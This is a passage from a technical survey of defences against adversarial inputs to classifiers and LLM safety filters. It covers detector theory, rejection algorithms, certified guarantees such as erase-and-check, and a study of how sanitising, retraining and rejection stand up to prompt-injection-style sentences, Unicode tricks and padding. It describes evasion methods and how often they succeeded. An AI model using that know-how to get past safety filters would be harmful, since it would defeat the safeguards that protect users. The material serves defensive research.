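The theorem states that anyone with such a detector can build an ordinary classifier, with no option to reject, whose worst-case risk at distance $\varepsilon/2$ is no higher. The classifier also makes no more errors on unaltered messages.

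To see why, suppose a detector is robust on a message at a distance of four, where distance is the number of replaced characters. An attacker replaces two characters. The new classifier runs the detector on the altered message and uses its label if it gives one. If the detector rejects the message, the classifier searches all texts within a distance of two from the altered message until it finds one that the detector accepts, and uses that text's label.

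The search always finds a text that the detector accepts, because the detector accepts the original message, which is only two characters from the altered one. The classifier may find a different text first, but that text is also at most two characters from the altered message, so it is at most four from the original. Any label that the detector gives within that distance is correct. The argument works for any measure of distance that obeys the triangle inequality, the rule that a direct route is never longer than a detour.

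Conversely, a robust classifier can be turned into a detector. Suppose a classifier correctly labels every version of a message with up to two replaced characters. The detector rejects an incoming text whenever some other text within two characters of it gets a different label. The original message passes because every text that close to it gets the same label. Suppose an attacker then replaces four characters and the classifier mislabels the result. Restoring two of the four produces a text that is two characters from both the original and the altered message. The classifier labels this halfway text correctly, so its label differs from the altered message's label and the detector rejects the altered message.

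The detector in this second construction rejects an unaltered message whenever a nearby text has a different label, so its accuracy on clean messages is only as high as the original classifier's accuracy under attack.

Tramèr compares the result to error-correcting codes, which add redundancy to a message so that the receiver can repair damage. A simple code sends each bit three times, so the only valid words are 000 and 111. The receiver can detect one or two flipped bits, because they never turn one valid word into the other. But it can correct only one, by choosing the nearer valid word. If one flip turns 000 into 001, the receiver recovers 000, but if two flips turn it into 011, the receiver wrongly chooses 111. In the theorem, the original messages are the valid words and the attacker's changes are the errors.

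### Checking published detectors

The theorem gives a quick way to check whether a detector's results are plausible. Tramèr took 14 published image detectors and compared the robustness each reported with the robustness of the best known classifiers at half that distance. In 12 cases, the detector's results implied a classifier far more robust than any then known.

Miller and colleagues (2019) reported results equivalent to 75% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a distance of 2.9. Those results imply that a classifier could reach 75% robust accuracy at a distance of 1.45, where the best known classifier reached 30%. Raghuram and colleagues (2021) reported at most 19% false negatives and 20% false positives at a distance of 4, with 5% ordinary classification errors. Even if none of these errors overlapped, 56% of images would be safe from attack. The best known classifier reached 10% robust accuracy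 at a distance of 2.

These comparisons mean that either the researchers made a large advance in classification without mentioning it, or their tests missed stronger attacks. Tramèr considers the second more likely, since most of the tests used only fixed attacks, but the comparisons don't prove that the detectors fail. Detectors and classifiers with mathematically guaranteed results matched the theorem much better. One such detector had a guaranteed accuracy of 37% for changes of up to 8 brightness levels out of 255, and a comparable classifier had 39% for changes of up to 4.

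A factor of two can still be useful. *Two Heads are Actually Better than One* (2023) used Tramèr's results to show that combining rejection with learning from the test inputs can reduce the number of training examples needed for robustness.

### What the theorem leaves out

The classifier in the proof may be far too slow to use. For a 100-letter message in a 26-letter alphabet, there are about 3 million ways to replace exactly two letters and about 735 trillion ways to replace five. A practical detector could therefore exist without a practical classifier of the same strength. Tramèr argues that this is a weak defence of the 12 detectors, because current image classifiers seem to be limited more by training data than by computing power.

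Limited computing power may be a particular problem for safety filters, which often run on far less of it than the models they protect. In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) prove that for some language models no efficient prompt filter can work, because an attacker can easily construct harmful prompts that no such filter can tell from harmless ones. The proof doesn't establish whether today's chatbots are among these models.

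The theorem also requires a limit on how much the attacker can change the input. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that attacks on language models have no meaningful limit of this kind, since a harmful answer is a failure whatever prompt produced it. A request inside a long story may share hardly any characters with its plain version. An operator can count the changes when an attacker uses typos or look-alike characters, but that count is an imperfect guide to meaning. Changing one letter can turn a harmful request into a harmless one, and the theorem assumes that the correct label stays the same.

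Tramèr's detector takes one input at a time. A monitor that compares messages within or across accounts has extra evidence, so the theorem does not limit its performance.

### Rules for a fair test

Researchers have repeatedly broken published defences. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) describes attacks that broke 13, and *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) describes attacks that broke 12 for language models. A convincing test therefore needs an attacker who knows the whole pipeline, including the cleaning rules, the rejection threshold and what happens to rejected messages. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) recommends testing with attacks that account for the deployed defence, because fixed attacks can make a defence look safer than it is.

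How much access a test should give the attacker depends on the product. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) gives its adaptive attacker the defence's prompts and decision rules and up to ten rounds of queries, but not the model's parameters. That is reasonable for a closed service, but if anyone can download the guardrail, the attacker should have the parameters too.

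The test also needs held-out attacks. Carlini and colleagues warn that a defence can become specialised in the attack it trained on, and that testing several nearly identical attacks adds little. If a developer trains on one set of look-alike characters, new code words or a new way of hiding intent would be a better check than another set of look-alikes.

Testers should choose the threshold for a fixed false positive rate before the attacks begin and not change it afterwards, as in Shill and Nandi's tests. *Ranking Is Not Deciding* (2026) reviewed 21 published evaluations of defences against malicious documents planted where an AI system will retrieve them, and found that 12 gave no false positive rate at the setting intended for use. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) proposes reporting both the success rate of attacks and how much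 useful work the protected system still does, which would also expose a defence that blocks too much.

Testers should also set the number of tries in advance, as *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) recommends, and score each message by the attack that works best against it, as Bassani and Sanchez did. If the system raises alarms, an attack should count as a success only if it succeeds before the first alarm, as in the web-agent benchmark.

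A failed attack may also mean that the tester made a mistake. Carlini and colleagues suggest checking that a deliberate search beats random noise, that a larger permitted change never makes the attack less successful, and that success eventually reaches 100% as the permitted change grows. If any check fails, the attack probably needs fixing before anyone can draw conclusions about the defence.

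## What can be guaranteed against an adversary?

Unlike a test, a proof can rule out every attack of a given kind. Researchers have such proofs for both rejecting and cleaning inputs, but all of them depend on assumptions about the labels, the size of the attacker's changes, the simplicity of the classifier or the available computing power. Deployed safety classifiers usually violate at least one of these assumptions. For text, the guarantees closest to practical use cover only attacks that swap in known look-alike characters or add words to an otherwise intact request.

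### Rejecting inputs from a batch

Tramèr's theorem applies to detectors that judge one input at a time. *Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) proves a different kind of guarantee for a classifier that sees a whole batch of inputs before deciding which to reject. The guarantee holds even if the attacker knows the classifier and can change any number of inputs in any way.

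In their model, called PQ learning, the classifier trains on labelled examples from an ordinary distribution $P$. It then receives unlabelled inputs from a test distribution $Q$, which can be anything. If $h$ is the classifier, $f$ gives the true labels and $S$ is the set of inputs that the classifier agrees to label, the aim is to keep both of these rates low:

$$\text{err}_Q = \Pr_{x \sim Q}\big(h(x) \neq f(x) \text{ and } x \in S\big), \qquad \text{rej}_P = \Pr_{x \sim P}\big(x \notin S\big)$$

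The rejection rate covers only ordinary inputs, because an attacker may send only strange ones, all of which the classifier should reject. The rejection rate on $Q$ can exceed the rate on $P$ by at most the total variation distance between them, which is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. For example, if attacks replace 5% of ordinary traffic, the rejection rate rises by at most 5 percentage points.

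A small example shows why the option to reject makes the task possible. Suppose each message has a score from 0 to 100, and the harmful messages are those in some unknown range. The training data contain harmful messages at 40, 45, 50, 55 and 60, and harmless ones at 5, 10, 20, 80 and 90. These data fit a harmful range that ends at 60 or one that ends at 75. If an attacker sends only messages at 70, a classifier that has to answer will be wrong every time in one of the two cases. A classifier that can reject can avoid these errors by rejecting the messages.

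### The Rejectron algorithm

Rejectron, an algorithm by Goldwasser and colleagues, looks for other classifiers that fit the training data but disagree with the chosen one on many new inputs. Suppose the new batch has one message each at 15, 42, 50, 58 and 85, and five at 70. The operator sets the tolerance $\varepsilon$ to 10% of the batch.

1. Rejectron picks a classifier that fits the training data, such as the range from 40 to 60. This classifier would pass the five messages at 70 as harmless.
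2. It searches for another range that fits all the training labels but disagrees with the first on as many new messages as possible. The range from 40 to 75 disagrees on five of the ten.
3. Since 50% is above the tolerance, Rejectron rejects every score on which the two ranges disagree, which means those above 60 and up to 75.
4. It searches again using the five messages that remain. A range that included 15 or 85 would also include a harmless training message, and 42, 50 and 58 all lie between harmful ones. No range that fits the training data disagrees on any of them, so the algorithm stops.

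Rejectron therefore labels five messages correctly and rejects the five at 70. If the harmful range ended at 65, those five were harmless and the rejections were unnecessary, but no one could have determined that from the training data.

In each round, the search looks for the classifier $c$ that maximises

$$\text{err}_{\text{new}}(h, c) - \Lambda\,\text{err}_{\text{train}}(h, c)$$

where the first term is the share of the batch that Rejectron still accepts and on which $h$ and $c$ disagree, and the second is their rate of disagreement on the training data. With $n$ training examples, $\Lambda$ is $n+1$, so a single disagreement on the training data outweighs any possible gain on the new inputs.

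The proof that errors are rare relies on the true labelling being one of the candidates. If $h$ were wrong on more than $\varepsilon$ of the batch, the search would find the true labelling, or something that disagreed with $h$ even more, and Rejectron would continue. Rejectron rarely rejects ordinary inputs because it never rejects a training example and stops after at most $1/\varepsilon$ rounds. The rejected region is therefore built from a few simple classifiers and contains no training examples, so it is unlikely to contain many ordinary inputs.

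Seeing the batch matters because an attacker who finds one mistake can repeat it. Goldwasser and colleagues tested this on handwritten letters. Their attacker found one misclassified image of each letter and made 3,000 copies, changing a single pixel slightly in each. SelectiveNet, a neural network trained to reject doubtful images one at a time, had an error rate of 0.02% on ordinary letters and 76.8% on the adversarial test set. A very simple method related to Rejectron trained a model to tell the test images from the training images and rejected those that clearly belonged to the test set. It had a low error rate and rejected few ordinary letters.

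A chatbot can't wait for a batch before it answers, but an operator could run a method like this every day on past traffic, as Goldwasser and colleagues suggest for offensive images, and send the rejected items to reviewers. That would find repeated attacks, though only after some had succeeded.

### How much data the guarantee needs

With $n$ labelled examples and a batch of $n$ new inputs, both rates are, with high probability, at most about

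$$\sqrt{\frac{2d}{n}\log_2 2n}$$

Here $d$ is the VC dimension, a measure of how flexible a class of classifiers is. It is the largest number of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. Ranges on a line have a VC dimension of 2, because no single range can label three points harmful, harmless and harmful in that order.

For a class with a VC dimension of 10, the formula gives about 6% with 100,000 labelled examples. Reaching 1% takes about 4.6 million examples, and reaching 0.1%, the refusal limit in Anthropic's tests, takes about 600 million. A neural network's VC dimension generally grows with its number of parameters, so the formula gives no useful bound for a guardrail with billions of parameters and any realistic amount of data. Goldwasser and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can do much better in general, because for some classes the sum of the two rates must be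 at least proportional to $\sqrt{d/n}$.

Kalai and Kanade (2021), in *Towards optimally abstaining from prediction with OOD test examples*, get a better bound by charging a fixed cost $\alpha$ for each rejection, as in Chow's rule, instead of limiting rejections of ordinary inputs separately. Their algorithm considers every classifier that fits the training data and chooses rejections that minimise the worst loss any of them could imply. If an attacker corrupts a share $q$ of the test inputs and each error costs 1, the average loss is, with high probability, at most about

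$$\alpha q + \frac{2d\log_2 2n}{n}$$

With $d = 10$, 100,000 examples, a rejection cost of 0.2 and 5% of inputs corrupted, this is about 0.014. An operator who was told which inputs were corrupted, and rejected only those, would still incur 0.01 of that. The remaining 0.004 comes from not knowing which inputs are corrupted or what the true labels are.

Both results assume that some classifier in the class fits the true labels perfectly. This rarely holds for safety labels, because annotators disagree about borderline requests. Goldwasser and colleagues show that if even the best classifier in the class is wrong on a share $\eta$ of inputs, no algorithm can guarantee that both rates are below $\sqrt{\eta/8}$. For $\eta = 2\%$, this bound is 5%.

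Rejectron can also reject messages from innocent people if such messages are rare in the training data. If a service opens in a new country, many messages in the new dialect may look like attacks. Goldwasser and colleagues warn against using PQ learning to make up for unrepresentative training data, and recommend collecting better data instead.

### How much computation it needs

Rejectron repeatedly has to find the classifier that makes the fewest errors on a set of labelled examples. This is computationally intractable in the worst case, even for some very simple classes of classifiers. Developers train neural networks anyway, but ordinary training isn't guaranteed to find the best classifier, so the proof no longer applies.

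*Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (Goel, Shetty and colleagues, 2024) gave the first efficient algorithms for several basic classes of classifiers, including halfspaces, which separate two labels with a flat boundary. The method assumes ordinary inputs follow a well-behaved distribution, such as a Gaussian. It searches for a polynomial whose squared value averages much higher on the test inputs than on ordinary ones. Nearly all the inputs where that value is extreme must be outliers, so the algorithm rejects that region and searches again.

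*Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Chandrasekaran, Gkrinias and colleagues, 2026) improved the search by weighting each polynomial by the labels that the learned classifier assigns. This makes learning much faster for DNF formulas, which are rules of the form "flag if A and B, or if C and not D", similar to a keyword filter. The running time grows roughly as $d^{\log^2 s}$, compared with about $d^{\sqrt{s}}$ for the best earlier method, where $d$ is the number of yes-or-no features (not the VC dimension) and $s$ is the number of terms in the formula. But the result assumes that every combination of features is equally likely in ordinary inputs, which is not true of words in real messages.

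Some assumption of this kind seems necessary. In *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift*, Klivans, Patel and colleagues (2026) prove that without assumptions about the training distribution, rejecting individual inputs is computationally no harder than accepting or rejecting a whole test set, which seems easier. Both tasks are believed to be intractable even for halfspaces. Klivans and colleagues avoid this difficulty by letting the learner request labels for points it chooses before it sees the test set. A guardrail developer can ask annotators to label chosen messages, but the algorithm may need a label for an arbitrary list of numbers that corresponds to no readable message.

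### Attacks inserted into a stream

Safety classifiers usually receive messages one at a time. *Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention* (Goel, Hanneke and colleagues, 2023) models this as a stream of $T$ inputs. Ordinary inputs come from a fixed distribution, but an adversary can insert as many others as it likes, and the learner never finds out which ones were inserted. After each input, the learner predicts a label or abstains, and then sees the true label. Every wrong prediction counts as an error, but an abstention counts only if the input was ordinary.

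Suppose a message is harmful if its score is above an unknown threshold. If the learner can't abstain, an adversary can keep sending scores from the middle of the uncertain region and make it wrong every time. If the learner can abstain, knows how ordinary scores are distributed and expects a million inputs, it can predict the label that, if correct, would leave the larger share of ordinary inputs in the uncertain region. Each mistake then at least halves that share. After 20 mistakes, the region contains fewer than one in a million ordinary inputs, and the learner can abstain on everything in it. Messages the adversary sends there cause no more mistakes, and on average fewer than one ordinary input in the whole stream will land there.

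Goel and colleagues proved a guarantee of this kind for any class with a finite VC dimension $d$, with a limit on mistakes that grows with $d^2$. Blanchard, Edelman and colleagues (2026), in *Tight Mistake-Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections*, reduced that growth to $d$. For any positive number $\beta$ that the operator chooses,

$$\text{mistakes} \le \frac{d\,\ln(1+\beta)}{\ln(4/3)}, \qquad \text{expected abstentions on ordinary inputs} \le \frac{2T}{\beta}$$

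For a million inputs, with $d = 10$ and $\beta = T$, the learner makes at most 480 mistakes, and its expected number of wasted abstentions is at most two.

Results are much worse when the learner doesn't know the distribution of ordinary inputs. *Reliable Abstention under Adversarial Injections* (Edelman and Goel, 2026) proves that the total number of mistakes and wasted abstentions must then grow at least as fast as $\sqrt{T}$, even for some classes with a VC dimension of 1. The proof divides the stream into about $\sqrt{T}$ blocks, and only one, chosen at random, contains ordinary inputs. The learner cannot tell which one it is. Within each block, a prediction has roughly a $1/\sqrt{T}$ chance of being wrong until a particular input appears, which often never happens. An abstention has about the same chance of falling on an ordinary input and being wasted. Whether it predicts or abstains,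 the learner therefore adds about $1/\sqrt{T}$ to the expected total on each round, or about $\sqrt{T}$ over the whole stream.

They also gave an algorithm for halfspaces in two dimensions. *Distribution-Free Sequential Prediction with Abstentions* (Yu and Blanchard, 2026) covered every class with a finite VC dimension, but only against an adversary who plans all the insertions in advance. In November, Blanchard and colleagues lowered the bound for such adversaries to $\sqrt{dT}$, which is the best possible up to a constant factor. The table shows how the bounds grow with $T$, ignoring constants, the VC dimension and logarithmic factors.

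| Result | Ordinary distribution | Adversary | Growth | For a million inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blanchard and colleagues | known | can adapt | $\ln T$ | 14 |
| Blanchard and colleagues | unknown | plans in advance | $T^{1/2}$ | 1,000 |
| Edelman and Goel (halfspaces in two dimensions) | unknown | can adapt | $T^{2/3}$ | 10,000 |
| Yu and Blanchard | unknown | plans in advance | $T^{3/4}$ | 31,623 |

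Blanchard and colleagues also have a bound for linear classifiers against an adaptive adversary. It approaches $\sqrt{T}$ for very long streams, but includes a term of $p^5\ln^5 T$ for $p$ features. That term is about 50 billion for ten features and a million inputs, so the bound is useless at that scale.

The feedback in this model is also unrealistic for a safety classifier, because in most of these results the learner sees the true label after every input. Blanchard and colleagues consider a learner that sees the label only when it predicts, and find that it does about as well against an adversary who plans in advance. A safety service is closer to the opposite case, because reviewers label the messages the classifier held back, while the operator may never hear about a harmful message the classifier let through.

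In the model, abstaining on an inserted input also carries no penalty, but in a real service each abstention might take up a reviewer's time. Even if a bound held, it would limit only the total number of mistakes. A thousand mistakes in a million inputs may be acceptable for a spam filter, but not if the attacker can make all thousand fall on requests about weapons.

### Randomised smoothing

The best-known guarantee for cleaning is randomised smoothing, which protects a classifier by adding noise instead of removing it. The system makes many copies of an input, adds fresh Gaussian noise to each, classifies them all and returns the most common label. If the most common label has probability $p_A$ under the noise, and the runner-up has probability $p_B$, then no change smaller than

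$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\Big)$$

can alter the majority label. $R$ is called the certified radius, $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise, and $\Phi^{-1}$ is again the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. With only two labels, $p_B = 1 - p_A$ and the formula simplifies to $R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$.

Suppose an image filter labels 90% of a picture's noisy copies as unsafe, where the noise has $\sigma = 0.25$ and brightness runs from 0 to 1. Since $\Phi^{-1}(0.9)$ is about 1.28, the certified radius is $0.25 \times 1.28 = 0.32$. No attack that moves the picture by less than 0.32 can change the verdict, however much the attacker knows about the filter.

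The formula in the previous section gives the same distance for a linear classifier that is wrong on 10% of noisy copies. For a given vote, a flat boundary is the worst case, because with any other boundary the attacker has to move the input at least as far. The formula therefore gives a guaranteed minimum distance for every classifier.

The certified radius is small, though. Changing each of a CIFAR-10 photograph's 3,072 numbers by one brightness level out of 255 moves it a distance of 0.22. Changing each by two levels moves it 0.43, which is outside the radius. Changing each number in a 224 by 224 pixel colour picture by just one level moves it 1.52, because the picture has so many more numbers.

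More noise doesn't necessarily help, because it also hides the content the classifier relies on. If doubling $\sigma$ to 0.5 cut the vote from 90% to 70%, the radius would fall to 0.26. The system also has to estimate the vote from a finite number of copies, which limits the radius it can certify. With 1,000 copies at $\sigma = 0.25$, an operator who wanted 99.9% confidence could certify a radius of at most 0.62, even if every copy got the same label. Using 100,000 copies would raise that limit to only 0.95.

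A denoiser makes smoothing practical for a classifier trained on clean images. In denoised smoothing, the system adds noise to each copy of the image, runs the denoiser and classifies the result. The proof holds for any function of the noisy image, including a denoiser and classifier together, so a poor denoiser shrinks the radius but can't make the guarantee false. If the classifier alone labeled 60% of noisy copies correctly, the radius would be 0.06, and if the denoiser raised that to 90%, it would be 0.32.

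The diffusion purifiers described earlier rely on one random pass, whereas denoised smoothing takes a vote over many noisy copies of the picture. The certified radius comes from that vote, and a better attack can't reduce it. To get this guarantee, the operator has to run the denoiser and classifier hundreds or thousands of times per picture.

The certificate assumes that changes are small, but people trying to evade a deployed image filter can make large ones. Goldwasser and colleagues cite work by Yuan and colleagues (2019), who found that people posting explicit advertising images evaded filters with conspicuous changes, such as a large coloured rectangle over part of the picture. Such a rectangle changes the image by far more than any radius calculated above. The certificate also guarantees only that the label stays the same, so a picture the filter already mislabels stays mislabelled.

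### Guarantees for text

Gaussian noise has no direct equivalent for characters, but normalisation guarantees that the classifier receives the same text for every disguise covered by its table of look-alike characters. If the table lists five look-alikes for each letter of a ten-letter word, one check covers about 60 million versions of the word, but the guarantee does not apply to a version with even one unlisted character.

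*Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) presents a guarantee for attacks that add tokens to a harmful prompt. Its method, erase-and-check, runs a safety filter on versions of the prompt with different tokens erased, and flags the prompt if the filter flags any version. If an attacker adds a three-token suffix, erasing the last three tokens recovers the original request, so erase-and-check is certain to flag the disguised prompt if the filter flags the original.

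The guaranteed detection rate is therefore the filter's detection rate on undisguised prompts, and measuring it doesn't require any attacks. On AdvBench, it was 92% with Llama 2 as the filter and 100% with DistilBERT, a much smaller model. Kumar and colleagues had fine-tuned DistilBERT on prompts from AdvBench, so it would probably detect less than 100% of harmful requests from other sources.

Erase-and-check flags a prompt if any version of it is detected as harmful, whereas smoothing takes a majority vote. With a maximum suffix of 20 tokens, only one of the 21 versions may be the exact original, and the other 20 could outvote it. Flagging on a single detection works because the guarantee only has to cover harmful prompts, since few people try to make a harmless request look harmful. Kumar and colleagues report that this gives much stronger guarantees than randomised smoothing.

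The number of versions to check depends on where the attacker can add tokens. The counts below are for a prompt that is 100 tokens long after the attack.

| Tokens the attacker adds | Versions to check |
|---|---|
| Up to 20 at the end | 21 |
| Up to 20 in one block anywhere | 1,811 |
| Up to 3 scattered anywhere | 166,751 |
| Up to 20 scattered anywhere | more than $10^{20}$ |

Guaranteeing detection of adversarial suffixes takes little enough compute for a small filter, and covering a single block of adversarial tokens may be practical for high-risk uses. Covering scattered tokens quickly becomes impossible.

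Checking more versions of a prompt also creates more chances for a false alarm. If 21 checks each had an independent 1% chance of flagging a safe prompt, 19% of safe prompts would trigger at least one. The measured rates were much lower because shortened versions of a prompt resemble each other. With suffixes of up to 20 tokens, erase-and-check wrongly flagged 3% of safe prompts using Llama 2 and 2% using DistilBERT, which was also trained on shortened safe prompts. Both rates are still far above a 0.1% limit. Erasing words can also make a harmless message look worse. For example, the question about the frozen program becomes "How do I kill a" without its last few words.

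Kumar and colleagues also offer faster methods that check only some of the shortened prompts. One caught more than 90% of harmful prompts with automatically generated suffixes while checking 30% of the shortened prompts. But a shortened prompt it skips may be the only one that reveals the request, so the guarantee no longer holds.

Even the full method assumes that removing the added tokens leaves the original request, word for word. Erasing tokens can't restore a keyword that the attacker has misspelled or replaced. If the attacker rewrites the whole request as a story, none of the shortened versions will match the original request.

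## How do the three compare against attacks they were not built for?

The proofs in the previous section cover only a few kinds of attack on text. For other attacks, an operator has to rely on tests with held-out attacks. *Antares-Smaug*, a November 2026 study by Khan and Akhil P of Intel, used such tests to compare cleaning, rejection and raw processing on a single system. It used retraining to improve raw processing.

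The best treatment depended on the attack. Retraining on known attacks protected well against new sentences meant to steer the answer, but did little against new character changes. Cleaning rules removed nearly all the character attacks they were designed for, and about a third of the others. The best rejection check detected sentence attacks well but did no better than chance on character changes and padding. In the retry test, an attacker who could try 34 strings on each item beat each defence on more than a third of items.

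### How the Laya study worked

The system, Laya, is a general decision model, not a safety classifier. It receives a text, a question and a list of named answers with short descriptions, and returns a probability for each answer. *Labels Override Definitions in Jev-Style Typed Decision Models* (Azizi, Baghaei Potraghloo and Pedram, 2026) traces this type of model to Jev, a commercial product that appeared in September 2026 for routing messages, moderating content and triage. A guardrail does a similar job with a shorter list of answers, so Laya's weaknesses are a plausible but indirect guide to a guardrail's.

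Khan and Akhil P fine-tuned Laya on 2,818 examples, which raised its accuracy on unaltered test items from 74.7% to 87.1%. Unless stated otherwise, the results below are for this fine-tuned model. The test had 566 items with 3 to 12 possible answers each, and every item went through 81 fixed changes. Of these changes, 18 came from four families of attack that the defences could use, 49 came from nine families held out from the defences, and 14 were controls for working out which part of an attack mattered.

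| Kind of attack | Known families | Held-out families |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences that push one answer | commands, bare mentions of an answer | reworded commands, imitation replies, false claims of authority, obfuscated commands |
| Character changes | typos, capitals, some invisible and look-alike characters | other Unicode changes |
| Padding | irrelevant text | other irrelevant text, text that names an answer |
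| Changes to the list of answers | none | edited descriptions, extra answers |

The results cover only items that the model had answered correctly before the attack. A sentence attack succeeded if the model gave the attacker's chosen answer. A character change or irrelevant padding succeeded if the model no longer gave the right answer.

Success rates of this kind can be too high if an edit changes the right answer. In *DecisionRobust*, Lan, Liu and colleagues (2026) attacked Jev with edited texts and measured a success rate of 69.7%. The rate fell to 36.6% when they counted only edits that still let two other language models find the right answer. This problem is probably smaller for Laya, because most of the attacks leave the original text in place or change only how its characters are encoded.

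The Laya tests have other weaknesses. A language model wrote all 566 items and their labels, though a second model agreed with 94% to 99% of the labels in the larger sets from which the items were drawn. Most attack families had at most five examples, all written by the researchers, and every version of Laya used the same underlying text encoder. Khan and Akhil P expect the differences between defences to carry over to real traffic better than the absolute rates.

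### Why the attacks worked

The sentence attacks worked mainly by naming an answer. Before fine-tuning, a sentence saying that a particular answer was wrong still made Laya choose that answer on 31.9% of items, while a command that named no answer worked on only 5.2%. Fine-tuning reduced the first figure to 3.4%, but false claims of authority still succeeded on 37.5% of items.

Work by Azizi and colleagues helps explain this. Laya's input contains each answer's name next to its description, and the model relies mostly on the name. Deleting every description changed one version's accuracy by less than a percentage point. This also fits the finding that attacks on the descriptions succeeded on only 1.6% of items in the fine-tuned model. Khan and Akhil P had predicted that those attacks would be stronger than planted sentences.

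Character changes caused errors without any instruction. The most damaging one, inserting invisible characters, turned 72% of the fine-tuned model's right answers wrong. Across 16 character changes, those that increased the number of tokens more generally caused larger losses, with a rank correlation of 0.96. This supports the earlier explanation that a small edit can break familiar words into many unfamiliar pieces.

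### Cleaning with and without foresight

Khan and Akhil P wrote one set of cleaning rules using only the known attacks. The rules removed an invisible character, replaced look-alike characters, collapsed repeated words and deleted sentences that matched a list of suspicious phrases. Before producing any held-out results, they recorded a hash of the code, a digital fingerprint that would reveal any later change. They called this fixed set of rules the frozen sanitiser.

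They also wrote a broader "informed" sanitiser, knowing the list of held-out families. This makes it an unfair test of new attacks, but it gives an idea of how much knowing the attacks in advance helps. A third defence renamed the answers to A, B, C and so on, so that a name planted in the text would not match any of them.

| Attack | No defence | Frozen sanitiser | Informed sanitiser | Renamed answers |
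|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known sentences | 22.9% | 6.5% | 10.9% | 16.6% |
| Held-out sentences | 36.8% | 27.0% | 15.5% | 26.0% |
| Held-out obfuscated sentences | 15.5% | 11.3% | 15.5% | 9.9% |
| Held-out Unicode changes | 34.9% | 23.7% | 1.5% | 37.9% |
| Held-out padding | 21.6% | 21.4% | 26.6% | 22.0% |
| Held-out changes to the answers | 6.1% | 6.8% | 6.8% | 15.5% |

The frozen sanitiser cut known sentence attacks by 72% but held-out ones by only 27%. The gap was similar for the original Laya, at 82% and 26%. A developer who had tested the rules only on the attacks they were derived from would have greatly overestimated their effectiveness.

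Anticipating attacks made the most difference for Unicode changes. The informed sanitiser applies NFKC and removes whole categories of invisible characters instead of a few listed ones, which cut the attacks' success rate from 34.9% to 1.5%. A character can be disguised in a limited number of ways, and Unicode's categories cover many of them, so a developer can anticipate most without seeing an attack. New ways of phrasing a sentence are much harder to list, and 15.5% of those attacks still worked against the informed rules.

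The broader rules also did worse than the frozen ones on known sentences, and they made padding more effective than it was with no defence. Padding may have worked better because the informed sanitiser deletes duplicate sentences, and repetition can weaken an attack. In a separate test without any defence, success fell from 30% with one copy of a planted sentence to 18% with eight.

Neither sanitiser measurably changed accuracy on clean items. Renaming the answers lowered it by 2.1 points, although that could be chance. Renaming used no examples of attacks and worked about as well as the frozen sanitiser on held-out sentences, but it more than doubled the success rate of attacks that changed the list of answers.

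### Retraining on known attacks

Adding attacked examples also gives a model more training, so any improvement might come from the extra training instead of the attacks. To separate the two effects, Khan and Akhil P started again from the original Laya and trained a control on the same 2,818 examples plus 761 exact copies. The retrained models used the same 761 extra examples with known attacks added. The table compares the control with the model trained on all four known attack families.

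| Attack | Control | Retrained model |
|---|---|---|
| Known sentences | 20.0% | 0.4% |
| Held-out sentences | 33.4% | 3.4% |
| Held-out obfuscated sentences and padding that names an answer | 15.1% | 6.6% |
| Held-out changes to the answers | 5.0% | 2.9% |
| Held-out Unicode changes and irrelevant padding | 25.4% | 20.2% |

Against held-out sentences, retraining did far better than the frozen sanitiser, which left 27.0% of the attacks working. A model trained only on planted commands did as well on these sentences as one trained on all four families, lowering the attacks' success by 30 points. Even training on irrelevant padding lowered it by 15.8 points. The researchers had predicted that training on one family would help with that family and little else. The model seems to have learned to ignore any sentence in the text that names an answer, whatever its wording.

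The model learned nothing as general about character changes. Training only on character noise cut the share of right answers lost by 5.8 points under that noise and by 3.7 points under held-out Unicode changes, but it made the model 6.2 points more vulnerable to held-out padding. A likely reason for the limited transfer is that different character changes split words into different tokens, so training on one helps little with another. Oblakov and colleagues' Russian guardrail had a similar problem with wrong-keyboard text until its training data used the same letter mapping as the test.

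Each retrained model came from a single training run. Two runs of the ordinary fine-tuning recipe differed by 1.1 points per family on average, so chance is unlikely to explain a 30-point drop, but it could explain some of the smaller differences. Accuracy on clean items was 1.9 points lower than the control's (95% interval: 4.6 points lower to 0.5 points higher).

The split between sentences and characters also appears outside Laya. Lan and colleagues tested 30 decision models on edited texts and planted instructions. The model that best resisted the edits was fooled by them 11.4% of the time, but it gave the attacker's chosen answer to 55.3% of the planted instructions.

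### Rejecting suspicious inputs

The third defence withholds answers that look unreliable, without changing the text or the model. Low confidence is an incomplete signal because many successful attacks produced confident answers. When a reworded command succeeded, the model gave the attacker's answer a median probability of 0.97, so a system that sent only doubtful cases to a reviewer would have missed most of these attacks.

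The sentence attacks rely on names, so a better check deletes every answer's name from the text, runs the model again and measures how far the probabilities move. They move a lot if a planted name caused the answer. The other checks in the table reverse the order of the answers or remove one sentence at a time. The AUROC columns show how well each check separated successful attacks from the same items without an attack. The first column covers held-out sentence attacks, extra answers, and padding that names an answer.

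| Check | AUROC, sentences and related attacks | AUROC, Unicode changes and irrelevant padding | False alarms on new data (target 5%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low confidence | 0.69 | 0.84 | 15% |
| Answers in reverse order | 0.74 | 0.83 | 18% |
| Answer names deleted | 0.95 | 0.46 | 8% |
| One sentence removed | 0.71 | 0.66 | 14% |

Deleting names was the best check for attacks that use names and useless for those that don't. Checking for low confidence showed the opposite pattern, presumably because a model that can't read a text properly is less sure of its answer. An operator would need at least two checks to cover both kinds of attack, and each extra check adds false alarms.

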